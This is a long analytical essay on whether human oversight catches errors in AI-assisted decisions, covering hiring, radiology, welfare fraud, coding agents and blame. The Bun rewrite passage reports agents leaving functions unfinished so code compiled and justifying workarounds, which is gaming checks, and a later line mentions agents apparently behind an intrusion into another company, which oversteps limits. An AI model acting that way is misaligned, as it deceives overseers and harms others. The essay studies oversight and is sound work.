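The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct software that discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the applicants. Each added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of an invested loan to pay back.

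The researchers then trained two kinds of software to predict who would do well. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" kind ignored gender and nationality.

Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third of the professionals had no software, a third saw the fair software's grades, and a third saw the generic software's grades after a warning that relying on them could lead to discrimination. The researchers paid the professionals according to how many sums a chosen applicant had solved or how much the applicant had repaid.

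Without software, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair software, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic software, they discriminated against women and Italians. The warning evidently did not prevent this, and they were no more likely to follow the fair software than the generic one.

However, they often went against the software. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore diagnose algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias. Yet even this weak influence changed which sex the group discriminated against. Frequent overrides by recruiters are therefore not proof of good oversight, because people can override software often without correcting its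 errors.

The experiment had low stakes, since participants earned about five euros and nobody got a real job. Most would have earned more by following either kind of software than they did by making their own choices, so their pay gave them no reason to correct the discrimination. This made the test a harsh one but not an unrealistic one, because a supermarket that judged its recruiters by how well new staff performed would create much the same incentive. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

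EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and "may even perpetuate it". Its experiment supports the first claim better than the second. It did not compare the professionals with software that chose applicants by itself. The professionals followed the generic software so loosely that they probably discriminated less than it would have alone.

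### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Radiologists deferred much more in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, singles it out as the clearest estimate of automation bias. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

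| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists read fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. They had the evidence in front of them, unlike the benefits clerk, who never opens the file, so putting the file on her screen might help less than hoped.

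The figures probably exaggerate what would happen in a hospital. The researchers invented the suggestions, and radiologists who used a real product that was wrong 12 times in 40 would presumably learn to distrust it. The middle column also doesn't measure unaided skill, because a correct suggestion may have helped with some of those ratings. Another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, did measure their accuracy without AI. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct ones helped the professionals a great deal. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, which is also when a check would be most useful.

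The evidence that explanations help overseers catch errors is discouraging, although Article 14 of the AI Act expects overseers to be able to interpret a system's output. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In other research it cites, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. A clerk who saw "refused because no payslip was found" could check that claim, but she might just find the refusal more convincing.

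### When adding a person makes things worse

An overseer who misses many errors may still be useful if she catches some and does no harm. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it, but the combination did slightly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone.

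Combining people with AI tended to produce better results than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better, presumably because people could not tell which of its outputs to reject. The combination showed losses on decision tasks but looked more promising on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

These averages come from older systems and cover tasks as different as spotting fake reviews and diagnosing disease. Later medical trials with large language models produced a partly similar pattern. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage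 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians presumably disregarded good answers, and others may not have asked the model the right questions.

More recent results are better for clinicians working with AI. In a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), some clinicians got the AI's opinion at the start and others got it as a second opinion. Both groups made better diagnoses than clinicians with conventional resources, but according to *AI Consilium* neither arrangement was automatically superior to the AI alone. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports that AI assistance significantly improved generalist physicians' plans for cases normally referred to specialists.

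These trials are encouraging about AI's ability to help doctors, but they are weak evidence about whether doctors catch AI's errors. They score the final answer, so a physician who copied a correct diagnosis from the AI would look as good as one who rejected a wrong one.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader adds safety only if the two readers do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Suppose the benefits office's software decides 10 claims in 100 wrongly, and a careful clerk working alone would decide 15 wrongly. If her 15 errors include all 10 of the software's, she cannot catch any of them. If they include none, she could in principle catch all 10, but only if she also deferred to the software on the 15 claims she would get wrong herself. The clerk's average accuracy does not show how far the mistakes overlap, but an office could find out by having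 clerks decide a sample of claims without seeing the software's proposals.

### Loss of skill

The overlap may also change over time, because someone who relies on a system for long enough may lose the skill needed to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) looked for this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the video during colonoscopies. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

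Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without AI, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so they had already learned to look for adenomas themselves.

The study cannot establish that AI caused the fall, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the workload or mix of patients may have changed in ways they could not fully account for. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over years. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the familiar highlights were missing, which would be easier to reverse. Either explanation would matter to a hospital that expected its doctors to take over when the AI failed.

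In the benefits office, the risk is greatest with new staff, who may never have done more than confirm refusals. A clerk who once decided claims herself can at least remember what a valid claim looks like.

### An oversight success in Pennsylvania

One of the best examples of successful oversight comes from a technical fault in a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff there decide which reports to investigate with the help of the tool, which predicts the risk to the child. For a time, the fault miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculates the correct scores and compares them with the staff's decisions.

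The staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault and they needed a supervisor's approval to override some of its recommendations. They had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, so they could often tell that a low score did not fit an alarming call.

This evidence comes from real work with real families, which makes it more persuasive in that respect than an experiment with invented job applicants. However, it covers only one agency, and people who are less likely to follow a wrong score may still miss some. The faulty scores may also have been unusually easy to doubt.

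These workers may have differed from the radiologists because they had information that the software lacked. A radiologist who disagrees with a suggestion is looking at the same image as the supposed AI, so she can reasonably suspect that it detected something she missed. A hotline worker has just heard a caller describe a child's injuries, and knows that the tool doesn't have that description. If so, an overseer is most useful when she has relevant information that the software lacks, and a clerk who phoned claimants would be a better check than one who reread the same documents.

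### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and found three approaches: some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials be free to depart from its recommendations, and some require that officials' involvement be meaningful. He objected to all three on two grounds.

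His first objection is that people cannot do what the policies require. They defer to wrong recommendations, override right ones, and often cannot judge how accurate a particular prediction is. Evidence on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend supports him. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score did not improve participants' decisions and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them. It also cites research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually reverted. Reverting could be good or bad, but it is hard to call it a reliable way to correct the tool.

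His second objection is that an ineffective check can be worse than none, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. A council may hesitate to buy software that wrongly refuses one valid claim in ten. If the supplier adds that a clerk will confirm every refusal, the council can assume the clerk will catch the mistakes and stop asking whether the software is good enough. It can also blame the clerk when a family loses its home after a wrongful refusal.

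Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. The benefits office could no longer count "a clerk checks every refusal" as a safeguard unless the council had tested how many wrong refusals clerks caught.

Green's first objection may be too general. The hotline workers responded to faulty scores, and the meta-analysis found gains where people were better at the task than the AI. This evidence suggests that people are capable of oversight but fail at it under many common conditions. It gives little support to policies that require oversight everywhere without checking which conditions hold.

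Other critics of Green's approach could say that correcting errors is only one of the overseer's jobs. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes several roles, including justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected and slowing a process down. This is a fair point, but these other roles do not help an office that promised accuracy, and an overseer who clicks through a case in four seconds hardly fulfils them either.

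In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that human overseers are unreliable. Democracies divide powers and review decisions because they do not trust officials to behave well unsupervised. Laux proposes principles for treating AI's overseers with similar distrust. His remedy differs from Green's mainly in emphasis, since both would make institutions check whether human oversight works.

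The most practical worry about Green's proposal is that governments might drop the human requirement without adopting the institutional one. If a council is going to buy the software anyway, a clerk who catches one wrong refusal in seven is better than no clerk, at least for the households she helps. Green could answer that the council buys the software partly because a clerk is supposed to check it. That is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe what the same council would have bought under a different rule. His demand for evidence does not depend on settling this, because a council that had to measure its clerks' performance would learn whether they caught errors.

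### Approving what agents do

Programmers now face the same problem at a faster pace. They increasingly use AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, with little supervision. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before most of these steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention.

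Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That alone does not show carelessness, since most of the requests are probably safe. So the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers, who did not know what the study was measuring, blocked the command 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

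An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The human check was almost entirely redundant, because the testers rarely caught the classifier's mistakes. They blocked only 6 commands that it would have allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number blocked to 943 (89.6%).

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most of the requests with the classifier, so the study needs independent replication. The testers worked in a test environment, where a destructive command could not hurt them, and a programmer might be more careful with her employer's database. But low stakes alone do not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were just as low at the start of a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice could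 fit the results if a person who reviews a few important actions is more alert than one who has already approved fifty.

The company's usage data offer some support for this. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual requests. A rejection does not necessarily mean the plan contained an error, since the user may have wanted something different. But the figures show that people do not approve everything by reflex, and that they engage more with a decision they can understand as a whole.

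### Reviewing what agents write

Programmers also review finished code. At many companies, a developer proposes a change in a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks this practice at a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

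The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests roughly tripled from early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved about twice as many as before.

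He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the human reviews may never have caught much. Some damage may also not have appeared yet, because counting reversals is a crude measure that misses security holes and code that nobody understands. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, so results may differ at other firms.

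Public code shows a less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI software. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for those with a trace was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat its code. The rate fell below 30% for contributors classed as "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, but it was already only about 50% for this group in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

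The most extreme case is Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he had AI agents translate it into the programming language Rust in 11 days. Bun's original code had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines, or about 91,800 a day. To keep up, one person working eight-hour days would have to read more than three lines a second. At a more realistic 500 lines an hour, reading each day's code would take 184 hours, which is a full day's work for 23 people.

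Sumner was the only engineer supervising the work, and he did not try to read every line. At least two other agents reviewed the code each agent wrote. They saw only the changes and were told to assume the changes were wrong. The translated program also had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Sumner read samples of the new code beside the old, watched the agents' output for problems and changed their instructions when he found one. For example, when he noticed that agents were leaving functions unfinished to make the code compile, and writing long comments to justify workarounds, he told the reviewing agents to reject such changes.

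By July 2026, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all since fixed, and the new version had also fixed 128 older bugs. This is an impressive result, but Sumner works for Anthropic, whose model did the translation, and his count includes only the faults found by then. The project also had unusual advantages. The old program provided a standard for almost everything the new one did, and Sumner knew it extremely well because he had written its first version. A benefits office has no complete set of correct decisions to test its software against, and it could not restore a family's lost tenancy as easily as an engineer can correct a line of code.

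When people move from approving each step to supervising the whole process, they also need to notice quickly when something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source of an intrusion into another company's systems until about a week after it happened.

### What improves detection

There is less evidence on how to help overseers catch errors than on their failure to do so, and much of it is indirect. More time probably helps, at least for someone who now has four seconds to review a claim or 20 seconds to review a target. In an earlier trial cited in *AI Consilium*, physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but also took longer. An office that introduces AI to save time should therefore be wary of counting on all the savings it expects.

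The number of decisions may matter as much as the time available for each. Anthropic's testers did worse as requests accumulated, so an office might do better to show its clerk twenty doubtful refusals a day than two hundred routine ones. If the software selects the doubtful ones, the clerk will never see the refusals it got wrong with high confidence, so the office should add some refusals at random.

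Training has mixed results. The experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, but experience takes years to acquire. Teaching people to distrust their first impressions is quicker but may not work. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial in which such a technique failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. Training in how to use AI looks somewhat more promising. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models after such training. The most useful lesson for the clerk might be a specific one, for example that the software often overlooks photographed payslips.

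Another approach is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar designs, in which people had to wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. Together, the designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less. The order alone may make little difference, since clinicians in Everett's trial improved whether the AI's opinion came first or second. But if the first judgement is recorded, an employer or a court could compare it with the final decision to see how often the software changed the clerk's mind, and whether the change was for the better.

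Overseers also need to know how often the system is wrong and how often they catch its errors. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they could not judge the outcome of their decisions without feedback. Airports insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. The benefits office could do the same with invented claims, and the supermarket chain could do so with planted job applications. If the clerk caught only one in seven, she and her manager would know that the check was not working.

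None of this helps if the clerk notices a mistake but is afraid to act on it. The hotline workers in Pennsylvania overrode faulty scores even when they had to ask a supervisor, which suggests that people can tolerate some obstacles when they are confident and the stakes are high. The recruiters and bankers, however, put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. None of these studies varied what happened to people who rejected a recommendation. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving two groups of clerks the same files and software, making only one group justify every override to a manager, and counting the wrong refusals that each group let through.

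## Competing accounts of when oversight is meaningful

Researchers can count the wrong refusals that a clerk misses in an experiment, but the count does not settle how many she may miss before her review stops being meaningful, or whether missed errors are the right thing to count. Four accounts address these questions, and they are easiest to compare on a single case.

Human review did not prevent Michigan's unemployment agency from wrongly accusing many people of fraud. Its software, MIDAS, flagged people for suspected fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them no longer checked. If they did not reply, it charged them with fraud and began to take their tax refunds and wages. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that an audit found 93% of these automated findings to be wrong, compared with 44% of findings in which a human reviewer had taken part.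 The difference does not show how many errors the reviewers corrected, because the cases they handled may have differed from the start.

Suppose the agency now has a caseworker review every alert. She has ten minutes to check each one against the claimant's file and his employer's wage reports. She can dismiss an alert before the agency takes any money, but she cannot see why the software raised it. She must justify each dismissal in writing, and her managers judge her unit by how much money it recovers.

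### What the reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and set four conditions:

- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, or enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it;
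- self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests suitable weight.

The caseworker has causal power, because her dismissal stops the accusation. If the software raised the same alert again a week later, she would have only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". Her epistemic access is partial. The wage reports show her that a claimant's income does not match what he declared, but not that his employer entered a payment under the wrong month. She may lose self-control by mid-afternoon, since this includes losing focus on work dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. Her intentions are also at risk, because the recovery target gives her an incentive to confirm alerts. Sterz and colleagues add that people who must report on every override may stop overriding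 when they cannot think of a good explanation.

Anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so oversight is effective when the overseer is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. A caseworker who confirms an alert she knows is false in order to meet her target is responsible but not effective. A caseworker who never received the wage reports may be neither responsible nor effective. This account is stricter than the Delft tracing condition, which a designer or manager could satisfy in the caseworker's place.

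The account by Sterz and colleagues is also deliberately vague about how much knowledge is "sufficient" and which intentions are "fitting", because both depend on the system being overseen, such as a factory robot or a university admissions tool. Its conditions are therefore more useful for identifying problems with a reviewer's job than for deciding in court whether the job was good enough. A well-informed and conscientious caseworker might still dismiss too many correct alerts. Sterz and colleagues could answer that she must lack sufficient knowledge, but the agency would have to measure her results to find out.

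### What the reviewer is for

Crootof and colleagues think nobody can judge a reviewer without knowing what she is supposed to do. They list nine roles. A person may correct errors, act as a backstop when the system fails, justify decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, or answer for the outcome. She may also slow the process down, connect the system to its users, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or merely "stand in" as proof that someone has done something about the problem.

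The caseworker does better in some of these roles than in others. At ten minutes per alert, she reviews 48 in an eight-hour day, which slows down an agency that used to accuse people automatically. She can correct errors that show up in the wage reports. But she would struggle to justify an accusation, because she does not know why the software made it and could only guess at the reasons.

Regulators often skip this question and assume that adding a person to a machine combines their strengths. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Working with a machine changes what the person does. For example, she may spend long periods monitoring it, which people do badly. After a class action, Michigan committed to involving a person in every fraud finding. The 44% error rate is a reason to ask what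 that person is meant to do and whether she has the means to do it.

A test based on roles can be too easy to pass if the agency chooses the role afterwards. If its caseworkers caught no errors, the agency could say it had wanted them to slow the process down. To prevent this, it would have to name the role before hiring anyone and accept that some roles, such as standing in, are not worth paying for.

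The philosopher Jovana Davidovic also starts from the aim, but she uses it to decide where in the system people should have control. She distinguishes five purposes: safety and precision, responsibility, morality and dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and the stability of institutions. If the Michigan agency wants accuracy, it should decide on evidence alone whether to keep the caseworker, and it might do better to have her test the software. If it wants someone to be responsible, it could choose its director. If it wants claimants to be able to object, the accused man needs an explanation most, perhaps including which wage record counted against him.

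The fifth purpose is to keep the public's trust in an institution, and the mere appearance of control might be enough to achieve it. Davidovic leaves open whether this is a good reason to involve a human. For the Michigan agency it would be a bad reason, because claimants who believed that someone had checked the alerts would be less likely to challenge a false alert.

Davidovic (2025) makes a related argument about weapons in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*. Most proposals for managing their risks rely on meaningful human control or appropriate human judgement, and she thinks such policies will be workable only with a careful taxonomy of the ways people can exert control. Even with a taxonomy, however, policymakers would still have to decide what to do when purposes such as accuracy and dignity conflict.

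### Distrusting the reviewer as well

Johann Laux proposes treating overseers with the distrust that democracies build into their institutions. In his account, a reviewer may fail because she lacks competence or has the wrong incentives. Laux also distinguishes reviewers who can influence a decision before it is made, like the caseworker, from those who check and correct decisions later, such as auditors and appeal bodies, and he distrusts both groups.

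His six principles would change much of the system around the caseworker. The agency would have to justify its oversight arrangement, ideally with tests showing that caseworkers catch false alerts. Outside auditors would serve for limited periods so that they did not grow dependent on the agency's goodwill. Groups would make some decisions, no single institution would hold too much power, accused claimants could appeal, and the agency would publish how its reviewers performed.

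Some of these principles conflict, as Laux acknowledges. Auditors who rotate are harder to capture but have less time to learn how the software works. Group decisions can cancel out individual mistakes, though he thinks two people are too few for this and recommends at least three. Three caseworkers from the same unit would not help much with the recovery target, because the target would bias all three in the same direction.

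Laux's account comes closest to one an inspector could check, because appeals, audits and published results leave records. But an audit may uncover a false accusation only after the agency has taken a man's wages and he has missed his rent, so the agency would also have to give him a chance to appeal before taking them.

### When a reviewer makes results worse

All four accounts allow for a reviewer who corrects errors. Such a reviewer seems to add nothing if they seldom disagree with the software, but frequent disagreement may do harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases.

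Suppose better software raises 1,000 alerts, of which 50 accuse honest people. A caseworker who confirms every alert leaves 50 errors. A more active colleague dismisses 60% of the false alerts, which removes 30 errors and leaves 20. But she also dismisses 5% of the 950 correct alerts, which adds 47.5 errors on average. The total is then 67.5, so the agency would have made fewer errors by accepting every alert without review.

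She breaks even when the errors she adds equal the 30 she removes. That happens when she wrongly dismisses 30 of the 950 sound alerts, or about 3.2%. More generally, let *e* be the share of alerts that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong alerts that she corrects, and *w* the share of sound alerts that she wrongly dismisses. She reduces the number of errors only if

*w* × (1 − *e*) < *c* × *e*, which is the same as *c* / *w* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

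With 50 errors in 1,000 alerts, the right-hand side is 19, so she must be more than 19 times as likely to dismiss a false alert as a sound one. If only 10 alerts in 1,000 were wrong, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely. As the software improves, the reviewer therefore has to be more discerning, and she has fewer errors to learn from.

| Reviewer | False alerts dismissed (of 50) | Sound alerts dismissed (of 950) | Errors left |
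|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Corrects 60%, wrongly dismisses 5% | 30 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| Corrects 60%, wrongly dismisses 2% | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| Dismisses 7.75% of alerts at random | 3.9 | 73.6 | 119.8 |

The second and fourth reviewers dismiss the same number of alerts, 77.5, but the fourth leaves far more errors. A perfect reviewer would dismiss 50 and agree with the software 95% of the time. A reviewer's rate of disagreement with the software is therefore poor evidence of how well she does her job, and an agency would need to plant cases with known answers to judge her.

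The calculation also counts all errors equally, which is hard to defend for fraud. The state loses some money when a sound alert is dismissed, but an honest person may lose their home when a false one is confirmed. The second reviewer removes 30 false accusations and lets 47.5 real frauds go, so she does more good than harm if a false accusation is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a missed fraud. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. At that ratio, she could wrongly dismiss nearly 32% of the sound alerts before she did more harm than good.

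More information can also lead overseers to raise more false alarms. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the overseers were language models checking finished work, half of it flawed. Giving them a detailed record of how the work had been done cut missed errors from 7 to none per 1,000 items, but raised false alarms from 195 to 300. The record was worth adding only if a missed error was about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. These results may not apply to people, but a caseworker given a long file of suspicious details might well become too suspicious in a similar way.

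The dilemma is also less severe for bad software. If 93% of alerts were false, as in Michigan, a caseworker who dismissed every alert unread would make 70 errors per 1,000 alerts, instead of the 930 she would make by accepting them all. That difference would also show that the agency should switch the software off.

When the software is good, one remedy is to have another caseworker check each dismissal. Suppose he correctly judges 80% of the 77.5 alerts that the second reviewer dismissed. He upholds 24 of the 30 good dismissals and only 9.5 of the 47.5 bad ones, which leaves 35.5 errors, fewer than the software makes alone. He also reads only 77.5 files instead of 1,000. This assumes that he is still right 80% of the time on cases that misled his colleague, which the agency would have to test.

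### Whether control matters apart from results

Even if tests showed that the software did better without reviewers, *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) would offer a reason for caution that does not depend on moral or political values. People can notice "defeaters", evidence that an AI system is mistaken or is working outside the area where it is reliable. For example, a caseworker might hear on the news that a large employer's payroll system had failed, and realise that hundreds of alerts relied on its records. This is a good reason to keep someone who can re-evaluate the system from time to time. But the argument still depends on results, so it would fail if the caseworkers never noticed any defeaters.

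The dignity argument does not depend on results. Its best-known secular defender was Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer who served as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In a 2013 report and later essays, he argued that letting a machine decide whom to kill reduces the person killed to an object. Nobody has considered whether this person should die, and he has no chance to appeal to anyone's humanity. On this view, the killing wrongs him even if he was a lawful target and even if machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers. The argument relies on the idea, familiar from Kant, that others may not treat a person's worth as one more quantity in a calculation, and it does not require belief in a creator.

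Critics reply that humans kill in the same way. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher objected in 2016 that it makes little difference to the victims whether a weapon is autonomous. A family under a piloted bomber cannot appeal to the pilot, who may never see them. Defenders of the dignity argument could condemn such bombing too, but their argument would then no longer be specifically about machines. Or they could say that the pilot, unlike a machine, had the chance to consider what he was doing, though it is hard to see why that chance should matter much to the people he killed if he did not take it.

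Accuracy is a harder problem, as it is for the Holy See's argument. A villager choosing which weapon an army used near her house would presumably pick the one less likely to kill her, though Heyns could answer that dignity is not just a matter of what people prefer. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, reviewed these arguments in 2019 and advised campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. Her advice seems right, because dignity matters when the two weapons are about equally accurate but probably could not outweigh many additional deaths.

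Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of the argument for human involvement in civilian decisions. In the strong form, a human presence in itself makes a decision more humane, while in the weak form it does so only because the human does something useful, such as considering someone's circumstances or letting them contest the decision. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky calls the idea that automated decisions inherently offend dignity "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic".

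The strong form awkwardly implies that even the benefits clerk's four-second click would be an improvement on software. The weak form avoids this problem. The Michigan agency could satisfy the weak form by giving the accused man a proper hearing before taking his wages, whether a person or software raised the alert, but an army cannot offer a hearing after a strike.

### The moral crumple zone

A person may also be in the loop to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When a complex system fails, the human operator protects it by absorbing the blame. The operator was the person nearest to the failure but had only limited control over it.

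A column in The Observer cites the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner, and the safety driver in Uber's test car as examples. At Three Mile Island, instruments showed an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water covered the reactor core. The operators made mistakes, but they were working with false information.

Crootof and colleagues describe a later case, in which the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another vessel on 21 August 2017 and ten sailors died. The captain had put an unreliable new navigation system into manual mode, without knowing that this removed safeguards and let different helmsmen take over the steering by accident. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong one. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. Nobody responsible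 for developing or deploying the system is known to have faced any consequences, and the Navy committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version on its destroyers.

The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues help explain why this kind of blame is unfair. An operator without causal power or epistemic access is not morally responsible for the outcome, so a court that treats her as responsible is mistaken. People in this position may themselves sense that they lack this power or access. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The study measured participants' perceptions, which would not protect a real operator if her employer or a court saw things differently.

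But not every operator who takes the blame is in a crumple zone. The Michigan caseworker has ten minutes, the wage reports and the power to dismiss an alert. If the reports plainly showed that a man was innocent and she accused him without looking at them, she deserves some of the blame. Her managers deserve some too if they set a target that discouraged her from looking. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same outcome, so blaming the managers does not excuse her.

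### Replies to the responsibility-gap argument

Using a human operator as a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, is tempting partly because people dislike the alternative, a harm for which nobody is to blame. Matthias thought that learning machines would often create such responsibility gaps. Two philosophers have questioned whether these gaps should worry us.

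Daniel Tigard denies that the gaps exist. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that responsibility is a flexible set of practices rather than a single property that someone must have for each harm. Holding someone responsible may mean judging her character, asking for her reasons, or imposing a sanction. When one of these makes no sense, another often does. Tigard thinks such practices can extend to machines. If the fraud software wrongly flagged a man, the agency could demand an explanation from its director, compensate the man, and correct or withdraw the software.

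These responses are all sensible, but they may not fill the gap that Matthias described. He asked whether anyone could fairly be blamed, and correcting software is not the same as blaming someone. A man who has lost his savings might accept compensation and still feel that someone should be at fault. Tigard's reply is more convincing when it argues that society can still respond to harm caused by a learning machine than when it denies that there are cases where no one can fairly be blamed.

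John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two patients who have equal claims to it will leave one of them to die whatever she does, and may feel responsible for the death for the rest of her life. Danaher thinks that delegating such choices to a machine can benefit people by sparing them this burden, although it also has drawbacks.

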